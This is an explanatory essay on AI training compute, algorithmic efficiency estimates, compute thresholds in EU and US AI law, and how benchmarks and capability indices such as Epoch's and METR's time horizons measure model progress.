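Here *k* is the return on extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes using the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. But the estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models, and the result varies by generation, from fourfold a year using Llama 2 to twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error, the range runs from 1, which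 would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Without using *k*, the paper measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell, based on the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. From 2023 to 2025, the median across score levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60. Individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. The author's overall guess was 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200.

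In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had made the starting training compute look too high. The author removed them, which lowered the average to 44× per year but left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remained. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. Even so, the author expected the training compute required to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

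MIRI's estimate is so high partly because it measures the rate of catching up to existing models. Once a model has an ability, other developers know it is possible and can train on that model's outputs. The first developer to pursue an ability has neither advantage. The catch-up rate therefore shows how quickly more people can afford an existing dangerous ability, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict how fast the best models will improve.

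If an ability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be 9 times lower after two years. The last column of this table is for H100 chips, assumed to run at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
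| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 380 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 27 |

At the slowest of these rates of progress, the developer still needs a large data centre, while at the fastest, a small company could do it with chips that fit in a few racks. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites the range from 3 to 60, warns that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

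### Where the gains come from

The multiplier may depend on the scale of the model as well as on the methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. The improvements they tested explained a gain of less than 10-fold. From other research, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested multiplied this by less than 10, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

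Most of the missing efficiency gain seems to appear only in large models. In scaling experiments described by Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending these trends to 10²³ FLOP gives a ratio of more than 20,000, but the extrapolation spans five or more orders of magnitude.

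If this is right, multiplying compute by a separate efficiency gain is misleading, because developers get part of the gain only if they also scale up. A company that stayed at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of 26 from the transformer, far less than 20,000.

Better training data may also explain some of the gain in efficiency. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that efficiency grows by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size are held fixed. Epoch AI thinks data probably accounts for much of the rest, since developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and material written by other models. Ho, who wrote Epoch's article, guesses that overall efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. He finds this hard to believe, because it implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between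 GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart but whose designs are not that different.

### Models that compute puts in the wrong order

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less because OpenAI focused on the stages after pre-training and applied them to a smaller model. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. On their average *k*, the gap of 0.56 corresponds to e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times the training compute with unchanged methods.

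Training compute also overstated what xAI's Grok 4 could do. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Some companies using their compute much better than others is a more likely explanation than a month of better methods. If methods kept improving fivefold every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

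In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. V3 became famous for its low training cost of about $5.6 million, which DeepSeek calculated from a reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 at $2 an hour. Spread over those hours, the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the formula is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ a second for each chip. That is about a third of the chip's 16-bit peak, so the reported numbers are at least consistent.

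The $5.6 million covers only the final training run and leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Such research can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A newcomer can skip much of that research by copying V3's published methods, but a developer trying to reach a capability first has to do the research itself.

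Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a similar accounting problem. An Epoch AI article on compute-based policy, written with Google DeepMind's policy team, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the compute that went into the teacher. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to 103 percent. The higher figure better reflects the compute needed to develop the ability the first time, and the lower one the compute needed by somebody who already has the teacher. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its o3 model partly from GPT-4.5. If later models gained abilities from GPT-4.5, less of its compute was wasted than its own scores suggest.

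Pre-training used to account for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so how developers used the rest hardly mattered. It matters now because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with probably less than 10 percent more compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Some of that improvement came from letting o1 think longer before answering, but Epoch AI estimates that the same extra compute would have achieved almost nothing in pre-training.

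DeepSeek got a similar result when it applied reinforcement learning to V3 to make R1-Zero. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent. The two stages together used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too close to V3's total to reflect the improvement.

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Reasoning training could not keep up that pace, because once it takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Total training compute might then become a better guide to what a model can do again, though operations in different stages would still contribute unequally to capability.

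### The evidence for compute

These cases mostly compare models whose developers used different methods. When the methods stay the same, compute predicts performance much better. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then used that trend to predict how GPT-4.5 would compare with GPT-4, which was trained with a tenth of the compute. GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted, or slightly better.

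The capability scores from Ho and colleagues also fit this. With *k* at 0.168, ten times the compute should add 0.39 to the score, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 more than GPT-4, so the extra compute probably helped as much as expected. GPT-4.5 disappointed because other companies had by then found cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

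Ho and colleagues find that, across the whole field, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This is weaker evidence for the effect of compute than it looks, because developers improved their methods during the same years they bought more chips, and the correlation includes the gains from both.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that much of the progress in methods also comes from compute, because researchers need it for experiments. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. The testing organisation METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

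In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Experiments raise *A*, but each further improvement may be harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of *A* settles at a fixed fraction or multiple of that rate, which they write as λ/β. They also assume that experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, *g*. It follows that

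growth rate of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the methods stay the same. They estimate ε at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so horizons grow at nearly 0.9 times the rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, horizons would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. The proportion holds between growth rates and not between amounts. Doubling the training compute of a single model, with the same methods, would lengthen its horizon by only 37 percent.

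Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. It would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

Those dates depend on ε staying constant as models grow. In a test on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single value of ε explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after an adjustment for Meta having trained its larger models on too little text for their size. But the gains shrank slightly in the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. If returns really are diminishing, the delays would be longer, and the week-long horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

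The model also assumes that research is limited by compute rather than by the number or quality of researchers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some support, reporting that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Their calculation uses a growth rate of 1.6 times a year for OpenAI's staff. The result would be very different if AI systems did the research, since their numbers could grow much faster, but the calculation explicitly excludes this feedback loop. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling roughly every month. Usage is not the same as research progress, but this growth makes the assumption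 harder to defend than it was in 2025.

The faster progress in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model. Ho and colleagues report that the doubling time of horizons may have fallen from seven months to four, and that their capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast that April. If growth in horizons were proportional to growth in compute, compute growth should have risen from about fivefold a year to about 17-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew roughly fivefold a year over the whole period since 2020. Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress to reasoning models, a change of method that compute growth did not predict.

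The model's prediction that a severe shortage of compute would slow progress may still be correct, but nobody has yet been able to test it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is still tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

### The leading models of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with a score of 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch lists no training compute beside these scores. The largest training run in its summary of known figures is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold each year, the largest would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but a leading model can fall far below such a trend, as GPT-5 did.

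Outsiders know more about the available hardware than about the compute used to train each model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. Twenty runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each total 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that site could have repeated Grok 4's training in five or six weeks. Lee expected the largest site's capacity to more than double by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. These are company-wide totals, and a company can divide its total among one very large model, a dozen small ones and thousands of experiments.

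## Should training compute decide which models the law covers?

A law that sets special rules for dangerous AI models has to define which models it covers, usually before anyone has tested them. Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rules apply.

### The rules in late 2026

Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Developers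 of general-purpose models below the threshold have lighter duties, such as providing documentation and having a copyright policy. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, a model can count as general-purpose from 10²³ FLOP.

The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's measured capabilities and its number of registered users. The list also includes the model's reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses in the Union have registered to use the model.

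The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Act requires the Commission to amend the limit when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the limit among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation. In September, *Beyond Training*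 (2026) still gave the limit as 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security and the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

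The 10²⁶ figure is still used in state law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies it to the combined compute of the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers who also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a test based on a developer's spending on compute, but the legislature replaced it with the same revenue test. Illinois also uses a revenue test. These tests spare small companies, but a laboratory with billions from investors may have no revenue if it uses its models only for its own research. In California, such a laboratory would still have to publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents.

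### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that a threshold should identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then determine the safeguards each needs.

Heim and Koessler favor using compute to make the first selection, partly because it correlates with a model's loss, and so with its capabilities. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and it will probably have more users who depend on it. They concede that every link in this chain is imperfect. Suppose that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are each 0.8, and that compute affects risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

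A developer can also calculate training compute before training starts, because a large run needs tens of thousands of chips and has to be planned carefully. A regulator can therefore require good security before there is a finished model to steal. Regulators cannot test a model's abilities before it exists, and forecasts of those abilities are unreliable.

Compute is harder to manipulate than a test score, which a developer can lower by training a model to do badly on the test. To stay under a compute limit without changing its method, a developer has to train the model less, which makes it weaker and so probably less dangerous. The limit also exempts most small developers, who can't afford to exceed it. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶.

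They also argue that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. But nobody has set up such a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures. The largest developers also run some of their own data centres, where no independent cloud company keeps the records.

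Other laws use similar filters. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. The threshold only helps officials decide which platforms to examine, since a platform does not change in any particular way when it reaches 45 million users.

The EU and California both also count compute used after pre-training, which now looks like a better choice than counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended. They recommended this because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14 percent. They also thought later training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero has since used much more compute than such fine-tuning and had a much larger effect.

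### The case against a fixed number

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues that fixed compute limits will probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points out that none of the policies gives a reason for setting its limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns improvements in small models. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, better training methods and training on the outputs of stronger models. She expects a new architecture to change the relationship between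 compute and performance again.

Her comparisons overstate the problem somewhat, because they count parameters instead of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on only 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about 5 times as much compute. A limit set between those two amounts would still cover Falcon, the weaker model, and not Llama.

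Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose the right compute threshold. To justify one, regulators would have to know at what scale a particular danger appears, but scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss. Researchers have found that performance at writing code improves fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while many other abilities improve erratically. Forecasters often fit these laws to fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires training a model, and small errors in the fit grow when they extrapolate over several orders of magnitude.

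It is also unclear how to count training compute. The policies did not specify whether to count all of a model's parameters when it uses only some of them on each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. They also did not specify how to treat a system that passes its work through several models, each below the limit. Developers often publish models that others then train further, so there may be no single company that knows the total. The executive order set a lower limit for models trained primarily on biological data, so a developer could have avoided that limit by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the data.

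A training limit also does not cover what happens after training. Hooker cites estimates that better prompting, tools and extra computation during use can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. *Beyond Training* describes four ways to get a model with leading capabilities while staying below the limit: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and spending more compute when the model runs. It concludes, much as Heim and Koessler do, that a threshold helps identify models at the training stage but does not govern what people do with them afterwards.

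### Filter or measure of danger?

The two sides hardly disagree about compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy for risk", and Hooker would keep it as one measure among several. Some of her objections therefore do not count against using compute as a filter that only selects models for testing. For example, she notes that two models with the same training compute get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training. This would be a serious flaw in a law that set safeguards by compute alone, but under a filter both models are tested, and the tests can reveal the difference.

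Her other objections do apply to a filter. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the limit can present evidence and ask for an exemption, but a dangerous model below the limit may never be tested. The filter therefore has to be good at catching dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones.

The next table applies three limits to models whose training compute is either estimated by Epoch AI or implied by their developers' figures. The limit in the last column is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run.

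| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | Above a tenth of the largest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which beat Llama in most of DeepSeek's tests. The Commission could still designate V3 under Annex XIII, but officials would first have to identify it.

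### Harm from small models

A model far below every compute limit may still help people do harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, January 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35 percent had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with faked images. He based the size of each campaign on a real case, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts of a Brexit disinformation campaign, and divided the campaign into pieces of text, images and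 audio. Then he measured how much computing power each piece required on an Nvidia V100, varying uncertain details such as the length of a post or the resolution of an image.

Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough even for the highest estimates. Compute limits low enough to stop these campaigns would also affect a lot of ordinary work. Puri measured five legitimate uses, including protein structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls, and each needed more compute than any of the campaigns.

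The study measures how cheaply a model can produce the material for a campaign, not whether the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, though he expects they soon will be. Most of the harms he simulated are crimes that people already commit without AI. They are serious, but a phishing campaign, for example, does not usually give anyone a lasting advantage over a government. Heim and Koessler would leave much of this to criminal law and rules on particular uses of AI, which apply to models of any size.

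The study is more worrying as evidence of a trend. If equally small models eventually gain a much more dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, a compute threshold will not cover them. Puri notes that an attacker might need very little computing power to design one. The attacker would still need a laboratory, so Puri suggests guarding the materials and data as well.

### How many models should a limit catch?

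A fixed limit covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi expected tens more to pass the limit within months of April 2026. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning gave a 90 percent range of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 if the limit instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

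The European limit is still 10²⁵ FLOP, but it no longer covers only the most advanced models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler classed models trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP as the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the time. A year later, Grok 4 used 50 times the European limit, so models well behind the leaders now exceed the limit too. Heim and Koessler describe a limit that low as very cautious and the most likely to burden developers needlessly. It also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities badly, because that definition refers to the most advanced models and so changes as they advance.

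A limit set as a fraction of the largest training run keeps pace with the leading developers, but it can stop covering a dangerous ability as the compute needed to reach it falls. Suppose such an ability first appears in the largest model, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and better methods then cut the compute needed threefold a year. After two years, another developer can reach it with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a limit of a tenth of the largest will have risen to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 20 times what the second developer needs. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would just cover that developer's model, but not if the compute needed fell sixfold a year.

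A relative limit is therefore better for finding new abilities, while a low fixed limit is better for tracking old ones as they spread, as long as training a model with those abilities still takes that much compute. A relative limit also requires regulators to know how much compute the largest training run used, which developers often keep secret. One company could raise the limit for all its rivals by training a single enormous model.

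Hooker proposes a different kind of moving limit, in which regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. Whether this would give inspectors a predictable amount of work depends on which models regulators rank. The top 5 percent is 10 models if developers register 200 and 100 if they register 2,000, and most of the additional models might be trivial variations of existing ones.

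How many models governments should test depends on what testing costs and what harm it could prevent. Suppose that thorough testing costs $2 million per model and that a missed catastrophe would cost $20 billion. Testing a model is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Testing 200 models would cost $400 million, which is small compared with the damage, but governments may not have enough people who can do the work. Hooker reports a severe shortage of technical staff in government, and testing harmless models leaves inspectors less time for the others.

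Heim and Koessler argue that heavier duties should require better evidence. Notifying the regulator and running some tests are light burdens for a developer, so a crude measure like training compute is good enough to trigger them. Before ordering expensive safeguards, the regulator should have better evidence that the model is dangerous.

They do not think the limit should simply fall as methods improve. Lowering it would keep it tied to the same level of capability, but the law would cover more and more small developers. If society gets better at defending itself, or if models at the limit turn out to be safe, the limit should rise. They also think the EU Act may confuse two developments when it lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for an update. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but they do not make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

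### Adding to compute, or replacing it

Evaluation results indicate risk more directly than compute does, but they are available later and a developer can influence them more easily. The number of users helps identify models whose failure would affect many people, but it is of little use before release and would miss a model stolen from the developer's servers.

Effective compute seems like a natural compromise because it accounts for better methods. Anthropic tried it in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold during training, and also every three months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months.

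But effective compute has to be inferred from performance, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which tests to use or when to run them. They thought it suitable for a company's internal rules but advised regulators against using it. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but tied it to automated tests in areas relevant to risk, and added a second trigger for when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the danger from its models that it updates every few months.

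Another proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest choosing companies by features such as their spending on AI research and development. A company would then stay covered however it divided its chips among its models, and the rules could also address how it protects its research and uses models internally. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of counting FLOP, but a small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous ability would not be covered.

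California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report on these choices after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He had objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), concluded that compute was the most attractive threshold of those based on a model's cost, but that lawmakers should combine it with other measures for most purposes. It expressed doubt about thresholds based only on a developer's general characteristics, such as its size.

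How lawmakers combine the measures matters as much as which ones they choose. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that pass both a compute test and a revenue test, so the revenue test reduces the number covered needlessly but can also exempt some that should be covered. In the EU, a model is covered if it passes the compute limit or if the Commission decides to include it. Such a decision can bring in a small but capable model like DeepSeek-V3, if the Commission has the staff to find it and the evidence to justify including it.

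## What do test scores and task lengths tell us?

To designate a capable model that falls below its compute limit, the European Commission needs evidence of what the model can do. Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark score measures ability more directly than a count of operations does, because it is based on tasks the model has done. But it measures only the share of one set that the model got right, and it cannot go above 100 percent.

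### Tests that run out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) reported that the best systems went from solving about 10 percent of the problems to about 25 percent during the year. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder set called Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

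A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The next model can score at most 2.4 percentage points more than Astra, however much better it is. The test was hardly more informative at the start, when the best model scored close to zero. It could rank the leading models well for only about a year in between.

The scores of 5 and 97.6 percent also come from different versions of the test. Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 has 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, and the revision addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A model can lose marks because an official answer is wrong, and when scores are near 100 percent, a few such problems can determine which model ranks higher.

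Success on a hard test does not show that a system has become strategically significant. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that by 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. The article adds that saturation makes forecasting difficult because researchers replace each saturated test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable, so nobody can extend a trend line across both.

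### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index connects benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose models A, B and C were released in that order, and that A and B were tested on an easy benchmark and B and C on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so Epoch can compare C with A even though they have no benchmark in common.

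The method comes from Ho and colleagues. Besides each model's capability score *C*, it gives every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer adjusts all these values together until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 points should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50, one at 160 should score 88 and one at 170 should score 98. A ten-point gain on the index from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points to the score, but the same gain from 160 to 170 adds only 10, because the test is nearly saturated. The index can keep rising after individual tests have saturated, provided Epoch keeps adding harder ones.

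Epoch chose where to put zero and how large to make a point, so ratios between scores have no meaning, and a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Differences between scores mean more. On the benchmark above, ten extra points multiply the odds of success by e², or about 7.4, wherever the model starts. The factor is different for a benchmark with a different slope.

A gap in points can also be expressed as time. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At Epoch's rate, the two points that separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 in September amount to about seven weeks of progress.

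Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines the index and three other measures and finds the 2024 acceleration in several of them. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which mathematics and programming provide.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Without such units, we can't say that a model was a big leap or that progress is exponential. A small increase in score might mean an enormous change in what a system can do in the world, or almost none. This objection leaves rankings mostly intact, so the index can still show which of two models is better, but not whether the better one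 has passed a given threshold.

A high position on Epoch's index also does not show that a model can replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that topped the index at the time, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. It is not the time the model itself takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

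*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Choosing the shell script from a list of four files takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting part of a trading program to make it up to thirty times faster takes eight hours.

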